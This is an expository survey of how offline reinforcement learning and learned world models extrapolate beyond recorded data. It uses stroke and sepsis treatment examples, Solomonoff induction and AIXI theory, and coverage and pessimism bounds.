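# Extrapolation beyond observed data in learned world models and offline reinforcement learning

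## What a record of past actions can and cannot show

Offline reinforcement learning learns rules for choosing actions from a fixed record of past actions and their outcomes, without trying any actions during training. The record might contain patients' treatment histories, customer-service chats or a robot's attempts to grasp objects. A learned world model uses the same kind of record to predict what follows an action. Both methods produce estimates for actions and situations that are not in the record, and the record alone does not determine what those estimates should be.

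When a clot causes a stroke, doctors can dissolve it with a drug (thrombolysis) or pull it out mechanically (thrombectomy). Under current guidelines, patients who arrive more than 24 hours after the stroke generally do not get the drug. In *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, Churilov, Hayward and colleagues (2025) warn that comparing the two treatments in these patients means "extrapolating into emptiness".

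A model trained on the records will still estimate the chance of a good recovery for a patient who gets the drug at hour 30. In an invented example, the recovery rate among recorded patients who got the drug falls steadily from 40% at hour 4 to 20% at hour 24. A model that continues the straight line returns 14% for hour 30. One that levels off after the last data point returns 20%, and one with a sharp drop after hour 24, as if late treatment caused bleeding, might return 5%. All three fit every recorded patient equally well, so the choice among them depends entirely on the model's inductive bias, which is whatever leads it to return one figure rather than another.

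If a policy never takes an action in some set of contexts, the data do not determine that action's effects there unless a structural assumption links them to the effects of tried actions (*From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs*, 2026, Proposition 33). McCormick (2026), in *Position*, shows that if two mechanisms produce the same data but imply different answers to a question, any procedure that returns a single answer has a worst-case error rate of at least one half, at every sample size. Because the data distributions are identical, the procedure returns the same answers with the same probabilities under both mechanisms. Its probabilities of being right under each mechanism therefore add up to at most 1, so it is wrong at least half the time under at least one of them.

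### The vocabulary, with a sepsis ward as the example

The stroke case involves one decision, but most problems in this field involve a sequence of them. The standard way to describe such a problem is as a *Markov decision process*. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) set one up, with the usual parts, from intensive-care records of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

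The *state* s is what the record holds about the patient at a given moment: 20 variables, including vital signs, laboratory values and the treatment so far. The *action* a is one of 25 treatments, each combining one of five dose levels of a drug that raises blood pressure with one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid. The doctor chooses an action every four hours. The *transition* T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of each possible next state s′, for example that blood pressure is back to normal four hours after a large dose of fluid. The *reward* r is a number that scores the outcome, given here only at the end of the stay. The *discount* γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives three days (18 decisions) later counts as about 0.83 now. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Pei and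 colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation for real patients.

A *policy* π is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. "Give fluid whenever blood pressure is below a threshold" is a policy. The *behavior policy* π_β is the policy that produced the record, here the combined habits of the doctors on the ward. It may never have been written down, and often nobody knows it exactly. The *dataset* is a list of tuples (s, a, r, s′), each giving a patient's state, the treatment, the reward and the state four hours later.

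The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards over a whole stay, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the *Q-value* Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following policy π afterward. A learner has to estimate Q-values, and a network that does this for the sepsis problem outputs 25 of them for every patient state, one per treatment. But the record shows what happened after only one treatment for each patient at each decision.

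A *world model* instead estimates the transition, predicting the next state, and often the reward, from a state and an action. A *rollout* is the sequence of imagined steps produced by repeatedly feeding the model its own predicted state and the next action a policy picks. Starting from a real patient's readings on Monday morning, a rollout of eighteen steps predicts the patient's state on Thursday. A policy may score well in rollouts because of the model's errors, a problem known as *model exploitation*. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definitions for most of these terms.

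### Three kinds of gap

The record can fall short in three ways.

Sampling noise is the mildest problem. If 12 patients in similar condition got a certain treatment and 9 recovered, the estimated recovery rate is 75%, with a standard error of about 12 percentage points. With 1,200 such patients, the standard error shrinks to a little over 1 point. Sampling noise also includes gaps that arise by chance. Churilov and colleagues imagine a registry in which no patient aged 70 to 73 happened to get a thrombectomy, though younger and older patients did and nothing ruled it out for that age group. Another year of records would probably fill the gap, and until then it is reasonable to interpolate cautiously from the younger and older patients.

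The next gap is an action that is absent in a familiar state. The records include many late-arriving stroke patients, but none who received the drug. Another 100,000 such patients, treated under the same guideline, would add no example of it. *Feasible Fusion* (2026) calls this kind of absence structural, because the combination never appears "irrespective of sample size". In the notation above, π_β(a | s) = 0, and a is an *out-of-distribution action*. The term also covers actions that the behavior policy almost never takes, though for these the distinction from sampling noise is a matter of degree. An action with a probability of one in 10,000 takes about 10,000 visits to the state to appear, on average, so it is effectively absent from many datasets.

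The last gap is a state that nobody visited at all. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* gives two examples. If a hospital treats no tumors of the middle throat, a model that takes tumor site as an input has no data on which to base a prediction for such a patient. If the hospital treats only adults and the new patient is a teenager, the model can extend its age trend downwards and may be right, but the prediction depends on an assumption about how age matters. In sequential problems, a new policy can also create unvisited states. One that withholds fluid for several steps in a row may bring patients into a condition that the ward's doctors never allowed to develop, and every prediction about what to do next is then an extrapolation as well.

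Collecting more data with the same behavior policy closes only the first gap. Closing the other two requires either data from a different policy or an assumption about how recorded cases relate to unrecorded ones.

With 20 continuous measurements, practically no two patients share a state, so a familiar state can only mean one that is close to recorded states, and somebody has to decide what counts as close. Two patients with the same blood pressure but different kidney function may count as close for one treatment but not for another.

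A record may still cover a course of treatment that no patient received from start to finish, if each step appears somewhere in the data. For example, some patients may have gone from state A to state B, and others from B to C. A learner can combine these steps into a policy better than the one that produced the data. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this process, called stitching, as necessary for offline learning when the record contains no expert to copy. Stitching relies on the Markov assumption, since patients who passed through B must be interchangeable whatever their earlier history.

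### Why trying an action corrects a mistaken guess

A learner that can act has another way to close the second and third gaps. If it overestimates an action, it tends to choose that action, observe a result worse than predicted and lower the estimate. Underestimates are harder to correct because the learner avoids the action, so online methods include some deliberate exploration.

Offline, the first half of that loop still runs and the second half is missing. The learner picks the action with the highest estimate, and no outcome comes back. Choosing the highest of many estimates also favors those that are too high by mistake, and such mistakes are likeliest where data are thinnest. The usual way of computing Q-values, bootstrapping, which updates one estimate towards a target that contains another, can then spread the error to well-recorded actions. (The name for this is extrapolation error.)

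Levine and colleagues illustrate the limits of a fixed record with a result about imitation. In their example, a learner sees the correct action for every recorded state and errs with probability ε on states like those. Over a task of H steps, the best general bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε, because one mistake can lead into unrecorded states where it keeps making more. If the learner can instead run its own policy and get the correct actions for the states it reaches, the bound grows as Hε. For 18 decisions and an error rate of 1%, H²ε is 3.24 and Hε is 0.18. These are worst cases, and it is unrealistic to assume that an offline learner sees the correct action for every recorded state.

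Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) isolated the effect of acting in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by training pairs of identical networks on Atari video games. The active network chose the moves, while the passive one received the same training data in the same order and played only for evaluation. The passive network generally failed to learn adequately, even though the data were good enough for the active one. The two networks gave similar values to the moves the active network typically made, but agreed less about the others. Averaged over 57 games, they preferred different moves in more than 75% of states.

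In a harsher version, Ostrovski and colleagues copied a trained network, froze the original, and trained the copy on the data the original generated as it kept playing. The copy started out as good as the original and had as much fresh data as it could use, all from one fixed policy, but its play deteriorated rapidly in all but the easiest games. This result qualifies the claim that more data fixes sampling noise. The original occasionally moved at random, so every move had some chance of being tried, and a learner that kept a separate table entry for every state and action would eventually have learned the correct values. A neural network generalizes from the moves it sees constantly to the ones it hardly sees, and further training on the same lopsided data does not necessarily correct the resulting errors.

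Changing which actions the data contained did help. The passive network did better relative to the active one when the active network made more random moves. Randomness in the game itself, which sometimes repeated the previous move instead of the chosen one, made no substantial difference. The gap between the two networks narrowed considerably when the passive network generated 10–20% of its own training data, and closed when it generated half.

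Levine and colleagues report a similar pattern on physical robots. A system that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts worked well, but additional practice still improved it considerably. They consider it unacceptable, however, to deploy a half-trained policy on a hospital ward so that it can learn from its mistakes.

### What will happen, and what would happen instead

A model of the sepsis records can be used to answer two similar-sounding questions: how patients in this state fare under the care they usually get (the behavior policy), and how they would fare if the doctor did something different. Every record provides evidence about the first, and the answer is easy to check by holding back some patients, predicting their course and comparing the predictions with what happened.

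That check is weak evidence on the second question, because the held-back patients also received the usual care. McCormick shows this with simulated pea plants, training 60 small networks to predict the shape and color of offspring from those of the parents. The networks differed only in their random starting points and training randomness. Their training data came from a single kind of cross, and the question was about a different kind. Networks that practically tied for the best score on held-out data still gave different predictions for the new cross, with an average spread of 0.095 in their predicted probabilities. After McCormick added labeled data from further crosses, including the new one, the spread among the best networks fell to 0.029.

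Hidden causes make the second question even harder. Suppose doctors give the blood-pressure drug mostly to patients who look worse than their charts suggest, and the record holds only the charts. The drug will then appear to lead to bad outcomes, and a world model trained on the record will reproduce that pattern. Its predictions will be correct for the ward's usual practice, but they can be badly wrong for a new policy that gives the drug on the basis of the chart alone. This can happen even with good coverage, when the combination of state and action occurs thousands of times in the record, and more records of the same kind will not help. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that processes with different hidden causes can generate identical data and still respond differently to an intervention.

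Anyone who uses such a model therefore needs to know which of its predictions rest on evidence and which rest on the learner's assumptions. Even a better learner relies on assumptions. Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that weighs every computable hypothesis, must rely on its initial weights where hypotheses fit the record equally well.

For a single decision without hidden causes, *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) splits the value of a proposed policy into a contribution from cases where the behavior policy sometimes takes the proposed action, which the data determine, and a contribution from cases where it never does, which only assumptions can limit. Suppose the proposal is to give the clot-dissolving drug to every stroke patient, 20% of patients arrive after hour 24, and the other 80% recover at an average rate of 30% when they get the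 drug. The recorded part contributes 0.8 × 30% = 24 percentage points to the overall recovery rate. The late arrivals contribute anything from 0 to 20 points, so the overall rate lies between 24% and 44%. More records under the same guideline will not narrow that range.

An explicit assumption can narrow the range of possible recovery rates at hour 30. If the rate changes by at most one percentage point per hour, then the 20% at hour 24 implies between 14% and 26% at hour 30. This range is consistent with the straight line and the leveling-off curve, but it rules out the sharp drop to 5%. The registry cannot show whether the limit of one point per hour holds for hours when nobody got the drug, so whether it is safe to assume is a medical question.

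## What an ideal predictor learns about actions never taken

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed that a predictor for any kind of data should favor the simpler hypotheses among those that fit, measuring simplicity by the length of the computer program that expresses each one. Nobody can run this predictor, because it weighs every possible program, but it is a useful limiting case because it has unlimited computing power and a hypothesis for every computable pattern. If even this predictor cannot work out what an untried action does, a bigger network trained on the same record cannot either.

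### Solomonoff's prior and its error bounds

The construction starts from a *reference machine* U, a computer that can run any program. Programs are strings of bits, and a program of length ℓ gets the weight 2^(−ℓ). A 10-bit program therefore weighs 1/1,024, and every additional bit halves the weight. The prior probability M(x) of a data string x is the total weight of the programs that print x, whatever they print afterward:

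M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all programs p whose output on U begins with x.

The sum leaves out programs that only add bits to one already counted. Hutter (2005) points out in *Sequential Predictions Based on Algorithmic Complexity* that M(x) is also the probability that U prints something beginning with x when its input is fair coin flips. The predicted probability that symbol b follows x is M(xb)/M(x). This is ordinary Bayesian updating, in which programs whose output doesn't match the data drop out and the others keep their relative weights.

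Suppose the data are an infinite sequence printed by a k-bit program, and let the error at each step be 1 minus the probability that M gave to the symbol that came next. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) states the standard result that these errors, summed over the whole sequence, come to at most k ln 2 + O(1), where the O(1) constant depends on the reference machine but not on the sequence. For k = 100, the bound is about 69 plus that constant.

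The proof uses the fact that 1 − p is at most ln(1/p) for any probability p. Adding up ln(1/p) over the first n steps gives ln(1/M(x)), where x is the first n symbols, because the product of the step-by-step predictions is M(x). M(x) never falls below about 2^(−k), since the k-bit program that prints the sequence is always in the sum. The total error is therefore at most about k ln 2.

A similar bound holds when the data involve chance. If a computable distribution μ generates the sequence, the expected sum of the squared differences between M's probabilities and the true ones is at most K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant, where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ. If that program is 100 bits long, and ignoring the constant, the expected number of steps on which M's probability is off by more than 0.1 is at most about 6,900, however long the sequence runs.

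Neither bound limits when the errors occur, which matters for rare actions. If an action appears 50 times in a million steps, a total error of 69 allows M to be badly wrong all 50 times.

### Two meanings of "off-sequence"

Hutter calls the symbol that occurs at a given step *on-sequence*, and any other symbol that might have occurred there *off-sequence*. If tomorrow turns out sunny, "rain" is off-sequence. M predicts off-sequence symbols well because its probabilities for the next symbol add up to at most 1. As the probability of the symbol that occurs approaches 1, the probabilities of the others approach 0 at least as fast.

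A close relative of M does much worse. Hutter's predictor m replaces the sum over programs with its largest term, the weight of the single shortest program that fits. He builds a reference machine on which this goes wrong. In a 10-bit version, one program prints zeros forever. Another 1,022 programs of the same length each print zeros up to some step and then a 1, with a different program for each step from 1 to 1,022. (The one remaining 10-bit string introduces ordinary programs, so that the machine stays universal.)

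The true sequence is all zeros. At each of those 1,022 steps, the shortest program for "zeros so far, then a 1" and the shortest program for "zeros so far" both have 10 bits. The ratio of their weights is therefore 1, so m gives the value 1 to both the wrong symbol and the correct one, which is possible because m's values need not add up to 1. M gives the wrong symbol a probability of only about 1/1,023 at the first step, since one program predicts it and about a thousand equally short ones do not. Over all 1,022 steps, M's errors add up to less than 7. With 64-bit programs instead of 10-bit ones, m makes 2^64 − 2 errors, about 18 quintillion.

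The predictor m does even worse on random data, because its predictions are always powers of one half and so cannot converge to a probability such as 0.7. Much of M's reliability therefore comes from averaging over many programs, and a learner that keeps only the simplest hypothesis that fits the data may lose that reliability.

"Off-sequence" can also describe a history that never happened. Suppose a patient got no fluid on Monday, and we want to predict what Tuesday's blood pressure would have been with fluid. M gives a prediction, because M(xb)/M(x) has a value for every string x. Choosing actions depends on such predictions, but both bounds above sum errors only along the actual history, and their proofs don't constrain M's predictions after a different one.

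### Odds that the record cannot change

Take a machine with two levers. Somebody has pulled lever A a million times, and it has paid 0.5 every time. Nobody has ever pulled lever B. Two programs fit the record:

- a 10-bit program in which A pays 0.5 and B pays 0
- a 13-bit program in which A pays 0.5 and B pays 1

Real programs would be longer, but only the difference in length matters. Their weights are 2^(−10) and 2^(−13), so the odds start at 8:1 in favor of "B pays 0". Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the program gave to the latest observation. Both programs gave probability 1 to every payment of 0.5, so after a million pulls the odds are still 8:1, which means probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9. The odds would also stay at 8:1 if A's payments were random, as long as both programs gave them the same probabilities.

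The million pulls ruled out every program that was wrong about A, but they didn't change the relative odds of the programs that were right about A and disagreed about B. Records from other machines, on which people had pulled both levers, might help. A program that covers all the machines with one rule can be shorter than one that treats each separately, so M may carry a pattern over from one machine to the next. But the relative odds of programs that agree on everything in the enlarged record would still depend only on their lengths.

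Program lengths depend on the reference machine. On another universal machine, the program in which B pays 1 might take 10 bits and its rival 13, and the probability that B pays 1 would then be 8/9. Neither machine is the correct one. By the invariance theorem, switching machines changes program lengths by at most a constant, because any universal machine can run another's programs using a fixed-length translator. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that for sequence prediction the switch therefore changes the number of errors only by a constant.

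That constant is cheap on-sequence and expensive off it. Six extra bits in the program for the true environment add at most 6 ln 2, or about 4.2, to the bound on total error, and the sequence is infinitely long. But six bits are also exactly what it takes to turn 8:1 into 1:8, and no amount of pulling A will wear that difference away. (A neural network also favors some hypotheses over others that fit equally well, although nobody has written its preferences down as program lengths.)

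### When a trial is worth its cost

Now an agent chooses the lever and aims to maximize total reward. It assigns probability 1/9 to B giving a reward of 1 and 8/9 to B giving a reward of 0.

Pulling B once has an expected reward of 1/9, against a certain 0.5 for A, so the trial gives up 7/18 in expectation. One pull reveals B's reward, after which the original 8:1 odds no longer matter. If the reward is 1, the agent can pull B on every remaining step and gain an extra 0.5 each time. With n steps left after the trial, the expected gain is 1/9 × 0.5 × n, or n/18, so the trial is worthwhile if n is more than 7. With a discount γ and no final step, it is worthwhile if γ is above 7/8. This corresponds to an *effective horizon* 1/(1−γ), roughly the number of steps ahead that count, of more than 8.

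With a slight change to the bad case, pulling B either pays 1 or breaks the machine, after which neither lever ever pays anything. Trying B now has an expected value of 1/9 per step over the remaining time, compared with 0.5 for staying with A, so it is never worthwhile, however patient the agent is. The agent therefore keeps pulling A, still assigns a probability of 8/9 to the trap, and never gets evidence on whether the trap exists.

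An agent whose reference machine reversed the odds would expect 8/9 per step from B and pull it immediately, even though both agents reason correctly from the same million observations.

### What an ideal agent learns about its own policy

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, the general version of this agent, in 2000. AIXI applies Solomonoff's weights to programs that take actions as input and return observations and rewards. It then picks the actions with the highest expected discounted reward under the resulting mixture. Like M, it cannot be computed.

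AIXI does learn one thing reliably. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves a result known as *on-policy value convergence*. Let ξ be a mixture of environments that gives the true environment μ some positive weight, and let V be the value of a policy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For any policy π, with probability 1,

V^π under ξ − V^π under μ → 0

as the agent goes on following π. The proof uses the fact that such a mixture eventually predicts the entire future under π almost perfectly. The error in the value can be no larger than the distance between the predicted and the true distribution over futures, so it vanishes too.

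The convergence applies only to the policy the agent follows. In the lever example, the agent's estimate for "always pull A" is 0.5, which is correct, but its estimate for "always pull B" stays at 1/9 regardless of that policy's true value. An accurate forecast of its own reward is therefore not evidence that the agent has found a good policy.

*Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) defines a measure of how much remains untested. For each environment that the agent still considers possible, there is a gap between the value of that environment's best policy and the agent's current estimate for the same policy. The exploration potential is the average of these gaps, weighted by the probability of each environment. If B's reward is 0, the best policy is to pull A, and the agent's estimate for it is exact, so the gap is 0. If B's reward is 1, the best policy has a value of 1 and the agent's estimate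 is 1/9, so the gap is 8/9. This second case has probability 1/9, so the exploration potential is 1/9 × 8/9, or about 0.1, and it stays there until somebody pulls B.

A low exploration potential can be misleading because it depends on the prior. If the agent had started with a probability of 1/1,000 that B gives a reward of 1, its exploration potential would be about 0.001 on the same record. Leike proves that the reward the agent is missing is at most the exploration potential divided by the probability the agent assigns to the true environment. If B does give a reward of 1, this bound is about 0.001/0.001 = 1, which rules nothing out.

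AIXI does not always explore enough to find the best policy, even in the long run. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two standards for long-run performance. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if its value converges to the best possible value in every environment of a given class. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if its average shortfall from the best value goes to zero, so it may go on making mistakes at a falling rate. In 2010, Laurent Orseau disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

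Leike restates Orseau's result and proves it largely from on-policy convergence. In one environment, a safe action gives a reward of 1/2, and exploring brings a stretch of zero reward that gets longer each time. Suppose the agent explored forever. Its true value at the start of each exploration would shrink toward zero, and by on-policy convergence so would its own estimate. But this environment keeps at least its initial weight w in the mixture, so the agent's estimate for its best policy can never fall below w/2. The agent must therefore stop exploring at some point. Another environment matches the first one up to that point and changes afterward, and in it the agent falls short of the best policy by 1/2 at every later step. Orseau called this the "good enough effect".

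The problem extends beyond AIXI. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments, for any computable discount. In the first environment of their proof, "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0, so a strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making long runs of "down". In the second, a long enough run of "down" makes every later "down" give a reward of 1. The policy never makes such a run, so its history is the same in both environments, and in the second it loses at least 1/4 of the maximum value.

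Deliberate exploration helps. Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent for ordinary discounting, though it is not computable. Leike shows that *Thompson sampling*, which draws an environment at random from the current probabilities and follows that environment's best policy for a while, converges to the best value in expectation. In the lever example, it would draw "B pays 1" one time in nine and pull B. It would do so even if B might break the machine. Both definitions of optimality count an agent in a permanent trap as optimal, because no policy does better from there, so these guarantees don't protect against the danger of exploring.

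### Priors that stop exploration altogether

The trap in the lever example had a probability of 8/9 because of a three-bit difference. Leike and Hutter show how much more strongly a prior can favor a trap. For any computable policy π, however bad, they construct an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, and gives a reward of 0 forever after the agent first departs from π. They then give this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2.

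While the agent follows π, the two make identical predictions, so their odds stay at 1:ε. With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that any departure from π will bring permanent punishment. A departure is then worth at most 0.0099, and the agent will stick to π as long as it expects π to earn more than 0.01. Leike and Hutter call this the *dogmatic prior*. Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct one, and π gets every third bit right. AIXI with this prior will keep getting a third of the bits right, although random guessing would get about half right.

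The prior is still universal because it gives every computable environment some weight. On the reference machine that produces it, ordinary programs are only about 7 bits longer when ε = 0.01. For a sequence predictor, 7 bits would add about 5 to the bound on total error.

One could fairly object that nobody would choose such a prior. Leike and Hutter agree that the machine behind it is unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to require short translators to and from some standard machine, but that leaves open how to choose the standard. Markus Müller had earlier looked for a stable ranking of machines by how easily they simulate one another, but no such ranking exists. The lever example also shows that the problem can arise without malicious design, from a small difference in length between two ordinary programs.

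There are exceptions. If the agent cares only about the next reward, no threat of later punishment can affect it, and AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction. AIXI-like agents also learn to act optimally in Markov decision processes where every state remains reachable from every other, so there are no permanent traps, provided that the effective horizon grows without limit.

### Predicting outcomes when the actions are arbitrary

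Another problem with the error bounds is that they may be loose for real records. If a record is written as one long sequence of alternating actions and outcomes, the k in k ln 2 is the length of a program for the whole sequence, including the actions. When the actions come from dozens of doctors with their own habits, there may be no short program for them, even if the outcomes follow a simple rule. A guarantee for the outcomes alone would be preferable.

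Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane studied this problem in 2011. Their simplest case is a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before it and the other bits are arbitrary. Some programs print the data so far and then nothing more, so M's probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than 1. Without a correction, M never settles on the copied bits in some sequences. *Normalization* corrects this by dividing the two probabilities by their sum. M's error on the predictable bits then goes to zero for any computable rule.

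*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) applies these results to agents. It considers a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with everything else, in an environment where the reward equals the action, 0 or 1. For some sequence of actions, the probability that the unnormalized predictor gives to the correct rewards falls toward zero. AIXI's standard mixture avoids this because it takes the actions as input instead of predicting them. The normalized version of the variant also avoids it, and learns any deterministic computable environment along the actions taken. Whether anything similar holds for environments with chance is an open problem, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt it. Their proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, so they also do not know whether the agent itself would ever choose them.

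In October 2026 Bauwens and Kuznetsov gave the first rates. They note that the positive result of 2011 relies on a proof cited as a private communication, which they could not find in public. Their own theorem bounds the sum of the squared errors on the predictable bits, but the bound grows exponentially with the length of the rule's program, by a factor of a little more than four for each additional bit. The sum of the unsquared errors has no fixed bound. For some rules there are longer and longer strings on which it grows at least about as fast as log N/(log log N)², where N is the length of the string.

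The bounds are much better when the rule is a classifier, a program that reads an input and returns one bit. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from color ones, where the films are complicated but the rule is simple. If the classifier runs within a fixed time limit, the sum of the squared errors grows only polynomially with k, roughly as k³. The sum of the unsquared errors can still grow without limit, even for a classifier that always returns 0. It stays bounded if the predictor receives the inputs separately instead of having to predict them, which is how AIXI's standard mixture treats actions. This is a reason for a world model to predict outcomes given the actions rather than model both as a single stream.

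All these theorems hold however strange the actions are, but they cover only actions that somebody took, because an action that never appears in the sequence has no outcome there to predict. No stronger theorem could extend the guarantee to lever B. As long as everyone pulls A, the environments where B yields 0 and where B yields 1 produce the same sequence, so McCormick's result on mechanisms with identical data applies to any predictor, including M.

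## Checking which predictions the data support

In the lever example, the record clearly contains nothing about lever B. In a hospital's records, it is harder to find which treatments were never tried in a given state, because each state consists of 20 measurements and the doctors choose among 25 treatments. A gap matters only if a policy would lead to that state and choose that treatment, so the search starts by specifying a policy and working out which states it would reach and which treatments it would choose there.

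### Comparing a policy with the record

The *occupancy* d^π(s, a) of a policy π is the share of its time that it spends in state s taking action a, with later steps discounted:

d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a), over all steps t, with π choosing the actions.

Let μ(s, a) be the share of the dataset that consists of the same pair. The *concentrability coefficient* of π is the largest ratio between the two:

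C^π = max d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a), over all pairs (s, a).

Suppose there is only one state, and π always takes an action that makes up 1% of the data. The coefficient is then 1/0.01 = 100, and the dataset holds a hundredth as many examples of that action as π would have produced in the same number of steps. If the action is absent from the data, the coefficient is infinite. With many states, the effects of a rare state and a rare action multiply. If π spends 10% of its time in a state that makes up 2% of the data, and always gives a treatment that doctors choose there 5% of the time, the ratio is 0.1/(0.02 × 0.05) = 100.

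Because the coefficient is a maximum, one unrecorded pair makes it infinite, even if π reaches that pair only once in a million steps. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) mention that this can be avoided by setting aside a group of pairs that π rarely visits and counting the possible loss from them separately.

The coefficient compares single steps, not whole courses of treatment. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give an example with one state and two actions, where the data come from choosing between the actions at random and the policy always takes the first. The coefficient is 2 for any number of steps. But with 18 decisions, a method that looks for recorded courses matching the policy throughout would find only one in 2^18 = 262,144. Comparing single steps relies on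 the Markov assumption, as stitching does.

The procedure's weak point is estimating the occupancy, which depends on how patients respond to π. Those responses have to be estimated from the same data, usually with a world model. The occupancy estimate is well supported until π first reaches a pair that was not recorded, so it can locate the first gap, but any visits it predicts after that are themselves extrapolations.

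### Covering every policy or one good policy

Older guarantees for offline learning required a bounded coefficient for every policy. In a single state with 25 treatments, a perfectly balanced dataset gives each treatment 4% of the data, so this *all-policy* coefficient is at least 25. It can grow exponentially with the number of decisions if different treatment sequences lead to different states. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the requirement often overly restrictive in practice.

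Later analyses assume only that the data cover one good policy, usually the best one, whose coefficient is written C*. If doctors already choose the best treatment half the time, C* is 2 in the single-state case, however rarely they use the other 24 treatments. A value of 1 means that the best policy produced the data. Nobody can compute C* in advance, because that would require knowing the best policy, so in practice researchers can check coverage only for the candidate policies they have thought of.

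Even when the data only need to cover one policy, data from the states it usually visits may not be enough. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) studies problems where only the long-run average reward counts. In its example, the best policy stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1. The learner still needs data from the other state, where the reward is 0, to learn how to get back to the rewarding one.

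### What pessimism can guarantee

Data that cover a good policy do not help a learner that picks the action with the highest average reward. Rashidinejad and colleagues describe a problem in which the best action always gives a reward of 1/2, and each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If one of these other actions appears once in the data, it has a one-in-four chance of averaging 1. With ten such actions, there is a 94% chance that at least one averages 1, and the learner will then pick it over the best action, even if the best action appears hundreds of times. They prove that, for any dataset size of at least 500 samples, there is a problem where this learner loses almost 0.3 on average even though the best action makes up over 90% of the data.

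Pessimism corrects this by subtracting a penalty that shrinks as data accumulate. For an action seen N(a) times among A actions, Rashidinejad and colleagues use

b(a) = √( ln(2A/δ) / (2N(a)) ),

where δ is the accepted probability of error. With 25 actions and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.06 for an action seen 900 times and 1.86 for one seen once. The reliable action scores 0.44 and the lucky one −0.86.

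Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the idea to sequences of H decisions. They work backward from the last step and subtract a penalty Γ_h(s, a) from each estimated value. The penalty has to be at least as large as the error in the one-step estimate, for all pairs at once, with high probability. On that condition, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

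2 Σ E*[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)], over steps h = 1 to H,

where E* is an average over the states and actions that the best policy would visit. The factor 2 arises because the estimate for a good action may already be too low by Γ before the learner subtracts another Γ. If the penalty is 0.01 at each of 18 decisions along the best policy's path, the shortfall is at most 0.36. Penalties elsewhere don't enter the sum, however large they are. The theorem needs no coverage assumption, but if the best policy depends on an action that nobody took, the penalty there is as large as the possible reward and the bound may say nothing useful.

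For a finite number of states S, Rashidinejad and colleagues turn this into a bound that contains C*. Up to constants and logarithms, the expected shortfall of their pessimistic algorithm from N samples is at most

√( S C* / ((1 − γ)^5 N) ).

Quadrupling N halves the bound. The bound includes the factor S because the learner estimates every state separately. C* measures how thinly the data cover the best policy, and if it rises from 2 to 100, the same guarantee takes 50 times as much data. The effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) appears to the fifth power because errors at one step carry over into earlier steps.

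With 1,000 states, C* = 10, γ = 0.9 and total reward of at most 10, this formula gives about a billion samples to get within 1 of the best policy. The lower bound that Rashidinejad and colleagues prove for any algorithm uses the third power of the horizon and replaces C* with C* − 1, which gives about 9 million. Li and colleagues later settled the best possible rate for finite problems. These figures are worst cases and leave out constants, so they are better for comparing datasets than for deciding how many records to buy.

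The learner doesn't need to know C* or which policy the data cover. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that, in the single-decision case, the same penalty lets the learner do nearly as well as any action the data cover, even if that action isn't the best one.

### When a correct value class is not enough

The bound includes a factor of S, the number of states, so it is useless for 20 continuous measurements, where S is effectively infinite. A learner then has to generalize, typically by choosing a value function from a class, such as linear functions of the measurements or the functions that a network can express. The weakest reasonable assumption is *realizability*, which means that the class contains the correct function. Realizability and well-spread data are enough to learn a linear function for ordinary prediction, but not for sequences of decisions.

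*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proves that estimating a policy's value can take on the order of (d/2)^H samples, where d is the number of features and H is the number of decisions. This holds even when every policy's values are exactly linear in the features and the data are spread as evenly as possible over them. With 20 features and 18 decisions, the bound is on the order of 10^18 samples.

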